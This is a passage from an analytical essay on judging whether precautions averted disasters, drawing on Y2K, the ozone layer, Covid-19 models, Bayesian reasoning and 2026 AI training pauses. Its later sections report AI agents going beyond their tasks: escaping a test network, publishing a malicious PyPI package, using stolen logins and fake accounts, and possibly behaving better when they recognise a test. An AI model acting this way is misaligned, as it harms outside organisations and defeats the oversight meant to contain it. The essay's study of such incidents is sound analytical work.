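People who defended the spending replied that unprepared countries had benefited from repairs made for other countries. Umpleby reports that when Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking with important utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities without anyone telling the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, water networks and pipelines, so a repair made for one country could help many others.

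Late starters also paid less. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, repairs to business software cost one to two dollars per line of code in 1996, and people expected the price to pass four dollars by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents because automated tools improved so much. At three cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line accounting program would have cost 9,000 dollars, compared with at least 300,000 dollars in 1996.

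Quiggin doubted that early starters' knowledge could have helped late starters so much if the job really required checking vast numbers of individual devices. Umpleby's account answers this fairly well. Early starters had to test everything, but they published what they found, so late starters could go straight to the few types of equipment that were vulnerable. Quiggin also asked why Australia shouldn't have waited and used other countries' repairs, as Italy did. That might have been a good plan for Australia alone, but it would not have worked for everyone, since somebody had to find the faults and write the tools. Italy's experience suggests what one more country could have saved by waiting, but not what would have happened if the whole world had ignored the problem.

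The research firm IDC compared countries such as the United States and Britain with unprepared ones, including Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, and concluded that the world had overspent by 66 to 76 billion dollars, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission told Barton of the *New Zealand Herald* that the logic was flawed, because the unprepared countries relied much less on technology. His objection works well for Vietnam but poorly for Italy, where, as Quiggin pointed out, computers were everywhere. Even if IDC was right, the overspending was less than a quarter of the 320 billion dollars that the same IDC project estimated the world had spent, well short of the "most" that Quiggin claimed.

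Italy had also prepared, though it spent only about half as much as the United States per telephone line. Thomas quotes an estimate that spending in 1999 came to about 195 dollars per line in the United States, 97 in Italy and 38 in Venezuela, using telephones as a rough guide to the number of digital systems. This weakens the claim that preparation made no difference, but Quiggin could reply that half as much spending seems to have been enough.

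Fixing faults afterwards also worked better than many people had expected. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, gives the example of a small firm that writes its invoices by hand while it repairs the software. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, which had warned travellers away from Italy, but he and Quiggin largely agree on this point. In American surveys, more than 70 per cent of companies had Y2K faults before 2000, and the public noticed almost none of them. The government's Y2K council concluded that people could fix most such faults without inconveniencing anyone, which is close to Quiggin's case for fixing on failure.

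Some failures also went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Underreporting could make badly prepared countries look better than they were by hiding problems such as a broken payroll system, though it could not hide a national blackout.

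### A real fault, and too much spent on it

We know the fault was real from the clock tests, not from the comparison between countries. Turning a reactor's clock forward shows what its computers would have done on the day if nobody had repaired them, much as the river gauge shows whether the water would have come over the old dyke. Some of these faults would have been expensive or dangerous.

The spending was probably proportionate for power stations, hospitals, air traffic control and the main computers of banks, where waiting for a failure could have cost far more than the repair. For small firms and ordinary office equipment, the comparison supports Quiggin's view, because so many small firms did nothing and came to little harm. Quiggin says that when he served on the board of a government organisation, the board was under pressure to check whether the organisation's microwave ovens would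 still work in the new year.

The decision to spend may still have been reasonable. Guenier compares it to buying fire insurance, and notes that no insurance company would cover Y2K losses except on near-impossible terms. The Senate committee also judged the spending justified, given what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, when people expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into other equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Organisations had already spent much of the money by then, but Guenier knew of none of the major ones that scaled down its project as it learned more. He took this as a sign that the danger was serious, but it fits Quiggin's explanation at least as well, since managers who had nothing to gain by stopping would have carried on whatever the tests showed.

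Neither side can easily convince the other now. Quiggin's essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the date change, says that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. Australia's programme cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and the official evaluation of it was 17 pages long.

### The same test for AI companies

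A similar test of the 2026 pauses would compare OpenAI and Anthropic, which both stopped some training, with leading developers that carried on. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI might form the second group, if their internal records showed that they hadn't quietly paused too. Researchers would need separate measures of speed and safety, taken before and after the pauses. For speed, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index score and METR time horizon of each company's best model, released or not. For safety, they could count how many times per million hours of work each company's agents break into systems without permission. A single outside evaluator could also run the same tests at every company and record how often the agents get round restrictions.

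With only five companies, luck is hard to rule out. If the pauses had no effect, each of the ten possible pairs of companies would be equally likely to show the largest falls in speed, so there would still be a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed more than all the others.

The scores are also too imprecise. A difference-in-differences uses four of them, one before and one after for each group. If each score is uncertain by ±3 points and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by ±6 points, because the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of scores. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points. A single company would have to stop for about five months for the effect to be as large as the uncertainty.

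Similar trends are a bad assumption for these companies, because Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace before its pause. If Anthropic was gaining 28 points a year and a rival 14, then over six months that included a six-week stop, Anthropic would gain about 10.8 points and the rival 7. A researcher who assumed equal trends would conclude that the pause added almost 4 points to Anthropic's gain, when it actually reduced that gain by about 3.

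Spillover would be at least as much of a problem as it was for Y2K. Researchers take what they know to new jobs, companies read each other's publications, and Amodei openly hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices. If a company that never paused adopts safeguards that OpenAI developed during its pause, it is protected by work that others paid for, as Italy was. Both groups then become safer, and comparing them makes the pause seem to have achieved nothing.

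Rivals' reactions can distort the measure of speed in the opposite direction. Suppose one company loses 2 points by pausing, and a rival gains 1 point by hiring the first company's frustrated researchers. The difference between them grows by 3 points, although the two companies together have lost only 1. The pause therefore appears more effective as more work moves to rivals.

Most of the 2026 pauses also followed incidents, so a later fall in incidents does not by itself show that the pauses worked. OpenAI's agents would probably have caused fewer break-ins in the autumn than in July even without a pause, partly because July was unusually bad and partly because any company would have fixed the weakness behind the July break-ins. Comparing how fast companies advanced also has a selection problem. OpenAI limited work on Astra because the model's hacking ability seemed to be improving unusually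 fast, so without the limits the company might have pulled further ahead of its rivals than its past record suggests.

A pause that began on a date set by law would be much more informative, because no company would have chosen it in response to its own incidents. Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model in its own research could provide this evidence if it applied to some developers and not others. Each wait would set a developer back by at most about 3.5 points, so two could create a gap larger than the 6-point uncertainty, provided the companies didn't make up the lost time. Researchers would still have to check whether the other developers had sped up in response.

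A large difference in safety would be informative even if the companies had shared their methods, because sharing makes the groups more alike. If agents at the unbound developers kept breaking into other systems several times as often as those at the bound developers, with equally capable models and the same evaluator counting, borrowed safeguards could not explain the difference. If there were no difference, researchers would have to find out whether the unbound developers had borrowed those safeguards. If they hadn't, the result would suggest that the waits weren't needed to prevent break-ins, just as small firms having few problems in January 2000 suggested that most of them hadn't needed a Y2K consultant.

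This kind of comparison is impossible for the worst harm in the forecasts, a superintelligence that kills everyone. A court in Bari could lose its records without affecting a court in Sydney, so people could count failures country by country. But if a company that refused to pause built such a superintelligence, it would also kill everyone at the companies that had paused, leaving no comparison group.

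## Can a model of what would have happened settle it?

When an action affects everybody, researchers have no untouched group for comparison, but they can try to simulate one. They write equations to describe how something works and adjust them until the model reproduces what really happened. Then they remove the action and run the model again from the same starting point. This second run is a simulated counterfactual, and the difference between the two runs is the model's estimate of what the action achieved.

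The river town didn't need a model, because raising a dyke barely changes the height of the river, so the gauge showed how high the water would have risen anyway. If the council had instead built a reservoir upstream to hold back the winter rain, a gauge reading of three metres wouldn't show how high the river would have risen without it. A hydrologist could put that winter's rainfall into a model of the valley and run it with and without the reservoir. If the model gives three metres with the reservoir and 4.6 without, the reservoir kept the river from coming over the old four-metre dyke.

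The model's result can mislead if the hydrologist used the same model to predict the flood in September and it overstates how much rain runs off the hills. The model could still match the gauge perfectly if it also overstates how much water the reservoir holds back, because the two errors cancel. Running it without the reservoir leaves only the first error, so the model predicts a flood that would not have happened. The hydrologist would then be using the same faulty model both to issue the warning and to show that the warning worked.

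### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

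Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. Next, a loose oxygen atom pulls that oxygen atom off the chlorine, which is then free to react with more ozone. A small amount of CFC can therefore destroy a great deal of ozone.

Early forecasts of ozone loss varied widely. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a US scientific panel expected an eventual loss of 16.5 per cent, more than double the 7.5 per cent in a 1976 report. The chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records that the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in February 1984. That October, a British group led by Joe Farman detected a 40 per cent loss over Antarctica. This hole was local and seasonal, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the forecasts,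 but the models had not predicted it. Anyone using the 1984 estimates would have concluded that a ban on CFCs would avert little damage.

The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Molina and Rowland had calculated only reactions between gases, and had pointed out that almost nothing was known about other kinds. In the Antarctic winter the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and reactions on their particles release chlorine that destroys ozone when the sun returns. Researchers tested this explanation in 1987 by flying instruments into the hole, and found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) rising steeply where ozone fell. That September, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that later phased out most CFC production.

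Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. This world loses 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar losses last all year instead of occurring only in spring. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years, because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the summer radiation that burns skin has more than doubled at northern middle latitudes.

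The real loss by 2020 was only a few per cent, so if the simulation is right, most of the 17 per cent counts as averted harm. There is good reason to believe it, because the evidence of danger did not come entirely from a model. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, and the ozone hole had appeared before the treaty.

The weakest part of the simulation is the economics. It assumes that production grows by 3 per cent a year, reaching 3.8 times its 2020 level by 2065, even though people would have watched their sunburn get worse for decades. Some would surely have stopped buying the products, as many Americans did with spray cans in the 1970s, long before the treaty. The figure of 67 per cent therefore compares the treaty with a world in which nobody ever reacts, which is less likely than a late and clumsy ban. The figure for 2020 depends less on this assumption, because people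 would have had less time to notice the damage.

### A recovery with the right pattern

If falling chlorine levels are healing the ozone layer, the healing should appear at particular heights and in particular months. Researchers call this pattern a fingerprint because another cause would produce a different pattern.

The first signs of recovery came in September, when the hole is still growing and the weather disturbs it less than in October. Between 2000 and 2015 the average September hole shrank by about 4.5 million square kilometres, with an uncertainty almost as large. In a model that repeated the weather of 1999 every year, so that only the chemistry could change, it shrank by about 3.5 million. The hole of October 2015 was the largest ever measured for that month, which looked bad for the treaty. The same model produced a hole close to that size, but only when it included the eruption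 of Calbuco, a volcano in Chile whose particles gave the chlorine more surfaces to react on.

In 2025, Wang, Solomon and colleagues published a stricter test in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone*. They ran a climate model ten times with the same chemicals and greenhouse gases but different weather. The average of the ten runs was the expected pattern of ozone change by month and height, and the differences between runs showed how much weather alone can change ozone. They then measured how closely the satellite record matched the expected pattern. If *O* is the observed map of changes, *F* the expected map and *N* a map produced by weather alone, their measure is the covariance of *O* with *F* divided by the typical spread of the covariance of *N* with *F*. A large value means that weather alone would rarely produce such a good match.

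For 2005 to 2018, weather alone would produce a match this close less than 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also ran the model with only the greenhouse gases changing, and with only the ozone-destroying chemicals changing. After 2014, the chemicals explained over 50 per cent more of the match than the greenhouse gases did. The test could have come out the other way, because carbon dioxide also raises ozone in the upper stratosphere by cooling it.

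Solomon told MIT News that "with 95 percent confidence, it is recovering". The 95 per cent is based on how rarely weather alone would produce a similar pattern, which isn't quite the probability that the treaty worked. The result is weaker when the record is extended to 2023, and is then significant only at the 10 per cent level. The years after 2019 included Australian wildfires and the eruption of the Hunga volcano, neither of which was in the model. Wang and colleagues list this among their caveats, along with their reliance on a single model for most of the work.

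The size of the hole in any one year is much weaker evidence of the treaty's effect. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, reported in November that this year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because unusually strong winds circling Antarctica had kept the air above it cold. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine were still at the peak they reached in 2000, an increase of about 14 per cent on the season's average of 25 million. He used a peak that actually occurred, so his estimate doesn't depend on a guess about how industry would have grown, but for the same reason it gives the treaty less credit than the simulation does.

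The ozone models also make a forecast that could still prove wrong. If current rules stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Quantifying ozone recovery*.

### Covid-19

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour, a scenario the team called unlikely. Much of Europe locked down over the following weeks, and the first wave killed far fewer people than the team had forecast for no action. The lower death toll doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because governments and the public did act.

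At the end of March, another Imperial team that again included Ferguson estimated that the measures had averted 59,000 deaths in 11 European countries (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020). Their paper in *Nature* that June, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, put the total at 3.1 million by 4 May, with a range from 2.8 to 3.5 million. The total had grown about fiftyfold in five weeks, mostly because the simulated epidemic without the measures kept spreading while the real one slowed.

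The team worked backwards from recorded deaths to the infections a few weeks earlier that must have caused them. It used these to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, which fell from about 3.8 before the measures to 0.66 at the start of May. For the counterfactual, the team simulated the epidemic with the reproduction number held at its starting value.

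Blood surveys support the first half of this work. The model's estimate of how many people had caught the virus agreed closely with a large Spanish survey and with smaller ones in Austria and Denmark. But those surveys measured the real epidemic, so they can't show how the imaginary one would have gone, just as the town's gauge couldn't reveal the hydrologist's two mistakes.

Critics focused on Flaxman and colleagues' openly stated assumption that the reproduction number could change only on a day when a government introduced a measure. If Italians had begun staying at home out of fear a week before the lockdown, the model would still have attributed the effect to one of the government's measures. It attributed most of the reduction in transmission to lockdowns, which it estimated had cut transmission by 81 per cent. It couldn't separate the effects of the other measures because they had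 been introduced so close together.

Sweden never ordered a national lockdown, yet the model estimated that the country's reproduction number had also fallen below 1. The model allowed the last measure in each country to have a separate effect there, so it could attribute to Sweden's last measure, whatever it was, the kind of effect it attributed to lockdowns elsewhere. A fall without a lockdown might have suggested that people were changing their behavior on their own, but the model could not produce that result.

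In 2021 the statistician Vincent Chin, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues reran the analysis with another of Imperial's models, in which transmission depends on how much people move about. In that version lockdowns had little or no benefit, because transmission was already low when they began. Two models from the same university could therefore fit the same epidemic but imply different causes for its end. The result doesn't prove that lockdowns were useless, since an order to stay at home works by making people move less.

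The assumption that nobody reacts matters because infections multiply. At a reproduction number of 3.8, one case leads to about 790 new infections in the fifth round of spread. If frightened people halve that number to 1.9 without being ordered to, the fifth round has about 25. A counterfactual that leaves out this caution overstates new infections in that round by a factor of 32, and all the infections that caution prevented count as the government's achievement.

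The 11 countries had about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths would have been one person in every 120, nearly all within about two months. People would very likely have stopped filling restaurants and trains while that happened. Flaxman and colleagues conceded that their counterfactual ignores such changes and so overestimates deaths. They also noted that it doesn't allow for hospitals becoming too full to treat everyone, which would make it underestimate deaths.

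The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson measured the voluntary reaction in the United States in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020). They used phone records of visits to more than two million businesses, and compared places with different rules within the same local economy. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 points of the drop. People began staying away before the orders came, stayed away more where more deaths had been reported, and moved from crowded shops to quieter ones.

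Shop visits don't measure infections directly, and Americans may have reacted differently from Italians. Still, the 3.1 million is better read as an estimate of the combined effect of all the changes in behaviour, with orders responsible for an unknown part. Warnings may account for some of the remainder. People who stayed at home before any order did so because they had heard forecasts, seen reports from Italy or known someone who fell ill, and forecasters deserve credit only for the influence of the forecasts.

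### What a model should have to show

The ozone and Covid-19 models both matched the past well, so a good match is no reason to trust one more than the other. But the ozone model was better tested in other ways. Chemists measured its main reactions separately in the laboratory, whereas nobody could measure there how many Italians would have stayed at home without an order. The ozone model could also explain the record hole of 2015, which had seemed to contradict it, and researchers tested it in a way that could have shown a rival cause was responsible.

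Both counterfactuals assume that people keep behaving as before while the damage grows, which makes the action look more valuable. This assumption distorts the ozone estimate for 2020 less, because ozone damage builds up over decades rather than days. Any model of an averted disaster should at least include a run in which people react late and without being told to. If most of the averted harm disappears in that run, the official action made less difference than it seemed.

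A model should also give roughly the same answer when other people build it. If two reasonable versions disagree as much as Imperial's did, researchers should report the range between them.

### Models of AI progress

Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days is a simulated counterfactual. Such a simulation uses computing power, research staff and the help AI gives them to calculate how fast AI improves. The delay's estimated effect is the difference between a run with it and a run without it.

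Some of the inputs are well tested. Researchers have trained many models of different sizes and found that text prediction improves with computing power along a smooth curve. They know much less about how computing power and people combine to produce new ideas. A common way to write this is

pace of research = *C*ᵃ × *L*¹⁻ᵃ

where *C* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the computing power matters. If safety rules took away 30 per cent of a company's computing power for a year and left its staff alone, the company would lose a little under one month of progress with *a* at 0.2, two months at 0.5, and more than three at 0.9. The modeller chooses *a*, so the choice largely decides how much credit the rules receive.

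The forecasting record is mixed too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance, even in Kokotajlo's version, to the speed-up in AI research that the group reported in November. The miss is troubling because the model is meant to describe that speed-up. The ozone forecasters of 1984 also underestimated what was coming, but they recovered because researchers could take instruments into the ozone hole and find the reactions missing from the models. METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest equivalent for AI, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence it collected.

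A fair counterfactual for 2026 would also have to include how the companies would have reacted to events. A model that removes "safety efforts" and has OpenAI train at full speed through July repeats Imperial's assumption. Any company would probably have shut down a service whose agents had just broken into another business, so the run without safety efforts should keep that first shutdown and remove only what came from earlier warnings, such as the rulebook behind the August limits on Astra. Deciding what to remove takes historical judgement and can't be reduced to an equation.

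Fingerprints look more promising, since different causes should slow AI in different ways.

| Cause of a slowdown | Pattern it should leave |
|---|---|
| A safety limit on one class of models | Work on that class drops on the day the limit begins, and chips move to other work |
| A shortage of chips | Training and customer service both suffer, and computing power gets more expensive |
| Research getting harder | Every company slows gradually, and each gain costs more computing power than the last |
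| Votes against data centres | New capacity arrives late, while training on existing chips continues |

OpenAI's August figures fit the top row, because computing power for Astra-class models fell by more than half in a week while computing power for other models rose. To do what Wang and colleagues did for ozone, researchers would also need to know how much these figures vary in ordinary weeks. With a few years of internal records from several companies, they could measure that variation and then test whether a safety limit explains a slowdown better than a chip shortage does.

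### Models of AI catastrophe

*AI 2027* contains a counterfactual of a kind. Its two endings share one history until OpenBrain's leaders decide whether to slow down, and humanity survives only in the ending where they do. Both endings are invented, and what Agent-4 does in them is not based on any measurement, so comparing them can't establish that the slowdown would save humanity.

Nobody has checked the main steps of a model of AI catastrophe the way chemists checked the reactions of chlorine. Companies have seen AI agents break into computer systems, which is evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but no tested rule leads from those incidents to a superintelligence that wants to kill people and can do it. The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is partly about whether any such rule exists. Researchers also can't look for a fingerprint of reduced harm, because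 the harm has never happened and nobody knows what its decline would look like.

A numerical estimate can make it hard to see how little evidence supports it. A forecaster might believe that each month of delay lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. In a world of eight billion people, a one-month slowdown would then avert 80 million expected deaths, about 26 times Imperial's figure for all the Covid-19 measures in its 11 countries. Imperial started from deaths that hospitals had counted, whereas this result comes entirely from the forecaster's belief about delay. Someone who thought delay made no difference would calculate that the same month averted no deaths. Writing the belief down is still useful because other people can see exactly what they disagree with, but it can't confirm that the month saved anyone.

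Smaller harms are easier to model honestly, because a company can repeat them. OpenAI could put the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems into a sealed copy of the original test, once with the old restrictions and once with the new ones, and count the break-ins. Engineers did something similar when they turned a reactor's clock forward before 2000. Agents that recognise the copy as a test might behave better in it, so the company should first check that agents under the old restrictions break in about as many times in the copy as they did in July. For a superintelligence, the company would have no real figure to compare against, and nobody could be sure the copy would stay sealed.

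## How much does an uneventful outcome say about the danger?

If no AI disaster has happened by 2031, people will probably have neither a comparison group unaffected by safety efforts nor a model they all trust. They can still ask how likely that outcome would have been if the forecast of danger was right, and how likely if it was wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these likelihoods by the probability a person gave that possibility beforehand, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Safety efforts complicate the calculation because they make an uneventful outcome more likely even when the danger is real.

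### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster warns of a serious AI disaster before the end of 2030, and a reader gives the forecast a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent if nobody acts and 40 per cent if people do. If it is wrong, the chance is 2 per cent whether or not anyone acts.

Counts are easier to work with than percentages, so we can imagine 1,000 worlds, with the forecast right in 500 of them, and count how many of the 1,000 reach 2031 without the disaster.

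| What people do | Quiet worlds where the forecast was right | Quiet worlds where it was wrong | Chance that it was right, given a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 490 | 17 per cent |
| Act, and halve the danger | 300 | 490 | 38 per cent |
| Act, and remove the danger | 500 | 490 | About 50 per cent |

If people acted and no disaster came, belief that the danger was real should fall from 50 per cent to 300/790, or about 38 per cent. That drop is too small to refute the forecast, but even its defenders should lose some confidence unless the safety efforts worked perfectly. If nobody had acted, the same calm would have cut belief to 17 per cent.

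The more someone trusts the safety efforts, the less an uneventful outcome can change their mind about the danger. That isn't irrational, but they need separate evidence to support their trust in the efforts.

### Did the action make the difference?

In the 300 quiet worlds where the forecast was right, the action didn't always matter. The disaster had only an 80 per cent chance to begin with, so 100 of those worlds would have escaped anyway. The action saved the other 200, or two thirds:

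(0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 2/3

Here 0.6 is the chance of escaping with the action and 0.2 the chance of escaping without it.

The reader doesn't know whether the forecast was right, so she has to count all 790 quiet worlds. The action saved 200 of them, so there is about a 25 per cent chance that it averted the disaster. There is a 62 per cent chance that the forecast was wrong, and a 13 per cent chance that the danger was real and people were lucky. The action was still well worth taking, since it cut the risk of disaster from 41 per cent to 21 per cent.

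The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this quantity the "probability of necessity". *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines it as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists need the same number when they ask whether a chemical caused a particular patient's illness. Courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above one half. If the forecast was right, the action in the example passes that test, since it tripled the chance of calm from 0.2 to 0.6. Across all the worlds together, the action fails the test because it raised the chance from 0.59 to 0.79, which is less than double.

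The formula is exact only under two assumptions, and Tian and Pearl note that people rarely state them. One is that the action never causes the harm it is supposed to prevent. A pause might cause that harm if it let a more careless company take the lead. If the action does sometimes cause the harm, two thirds is only a minimum. At the extreme, the action ruins all 100 of the worlds that would have escaped on their own, and the 300 quiet worlds are all ones that it saved. The probability of necessity is then 100 per cent, but the net benefit is still 200 worlds, because the action saved 300 and ruined 100. The net benefit is the better figure for judging the policy.

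The formula also assumes that there is no selection bias. Suppose researchers estimated the 0.2 from companies that took no precautions, but those companies had safer systems to begin with and escaped harm 40 per cent of the time. The researchers would then use 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the formula would give one third when the truth is two thirds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) keeps Pearl's definitions and shows how partial knowledge of the links between causes can narrow the possible range.

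### How much depends on the inputs

Each row below changes one thing in the example and leaves the rest alone, except the last, which lowers both chances of disaster.

| Change | Belief in the forecast after a quiet outcome | Chance that the action averted the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The reader starts at 10 per cent | 6 per cent | 4 per cent |
| The reader starts at 90 per cent | 85 per cent | 56 per cent |
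| The action lowers the chance of disaster only to 70 per cent | 23 per cent | 8 per cent |
| The action lowers it to 10 per cent | 48 per cent | 37 per cent |
| The forecast was of a 10 per cent chance, and the action halves it | 49 per cent | 3 per cent |

The starting belief matters most. After the same uneventful outcome, a sceptic and a believer can both calculate correctly, yet the sceptic gives the safety efforts 4 per cent credit and the believer 56 per cent. The last row resembles the forecast of extinction that Mueller mocked. Surviving the decade would hardly support a claim to have averted extinction, because it probably wasn't coming anyway.

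The calm so far is even weaker evidence against the danger than these figures suggest. Few people who warn about AI expected a catastrophe by the end of 2026, and even the "race" ending of *AI 2027* puts human extinction in 2030. If a correct forecast implied a 1 per cent chance of disaster by now, the absence of a disaster should lower a reader's confidence in the forecast only from 50 per cent to 49.7.

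### Smaller events that should come first

A precursor is a smaller event that should come before the predicted harm if the forecast is right. Suppose a precursor has a 70 per cent chance of appearing if the forecast is right and a 20 per cent chance if it is wrong. It then appears in 210 of the 300 quiet worlds where the forecast was right and in 98 of the 490 where it was wrong. A reader who has seen the precursor but no disaster should put the chance that the forecast was right at 210/308, or 68 per cent, which is higher than her starting estimate. The chance that the action averted the disaster rises to about 45 per cent.

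If the precursor never appears, belief falls to 19 per cent and credit to 12. These changes depend on the ratio of 70 to 20. An event that was equally likely either way would change neither figure, however frightening it was.

Smaller events can test some of the steps in a forecast of a disaster nobody wants to cause. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) gives the example of "nuclear winter." Models predicted that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. Smoke from the huge oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted. Canadian wildfire smoke did reach the stratosphere in 2017, but it cleared much faster than the models implied.

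*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs too weak to be dangerous may never do anything unambiguously alarming, and that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt at takeover first. That may be true, but then a clean record can't count against their forecast, and an alarming incident can't count in its favour either.

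### The break-ins of 2026

The possible precursors are the incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic assessed four such cases in September, and the one that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The model got online and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

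Soares had already called the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "a warning shot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). On this reading, agents that break into strangers' computers to finish an exercise are an early form of the AI that the forecasts describe, which pursues a goal at people's expense. If sceptics had been right about AI, fewer such incidents would have happened.

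Sceptics say that people told hacking programs to hack and failed to contain them. OpenAI's staff had turned off some safeguards for the test. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that people have mounted cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that stories of dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors take danger as a sign of power. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says the agents weren't properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" humanises the agents and hides more important issues.

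If incidents like these had a 70 per cent chance of happening if the forecast was right and a 20 per cent chance if it was wrong, belief in the forecast rises from 38 per cent in this example to 68 per cent. A sceptic might say that badly secured hacking tests would have gone wrong 60 per cent of the time even if the forecast was wrong, and then belief rises only to 42 per cent.

Poor security explains less than the sceptics suggest. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported on its own tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model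 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

Anthropic also reran the PyPI case from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company had described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it also blamed the models for being reckless and for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue.

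But Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, tried to escape oversight or had any goal beyond the exercise. Forecasts of a takeover depend on those traits. The incidents are therefore good evidence for the forecast that capable agents will do reckless damage, and 70 against 20 seems fair for it. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone.

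People can disagree about whether a precursor has occurred even when a company has defined it in advance. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of AI automating its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

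### A quiet record may be an unexamined one

The number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases. It had missed a batch that contained a fourth, from January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

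OpenAI's count has grown in a similar way. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure policy in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers another four a month later, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but hadn't discovered or disclosed until months after they happened. By 26 September the company had also warned over 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026). A chart of these disclosures would show a sharp rise in the autumn even if the agents had behaved no worse than in the spring.

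The same problem makes a clean record weaker evidence. If investigators would notice the precursor in the example only half the time and they report nothing, belief should fall from 38 per cent to 31, not to 19. Finding nothing in a search of 481 million transcripts is much stronger evidence than a lack of reports from a company that hasn't looked.

### What a delay has to buy

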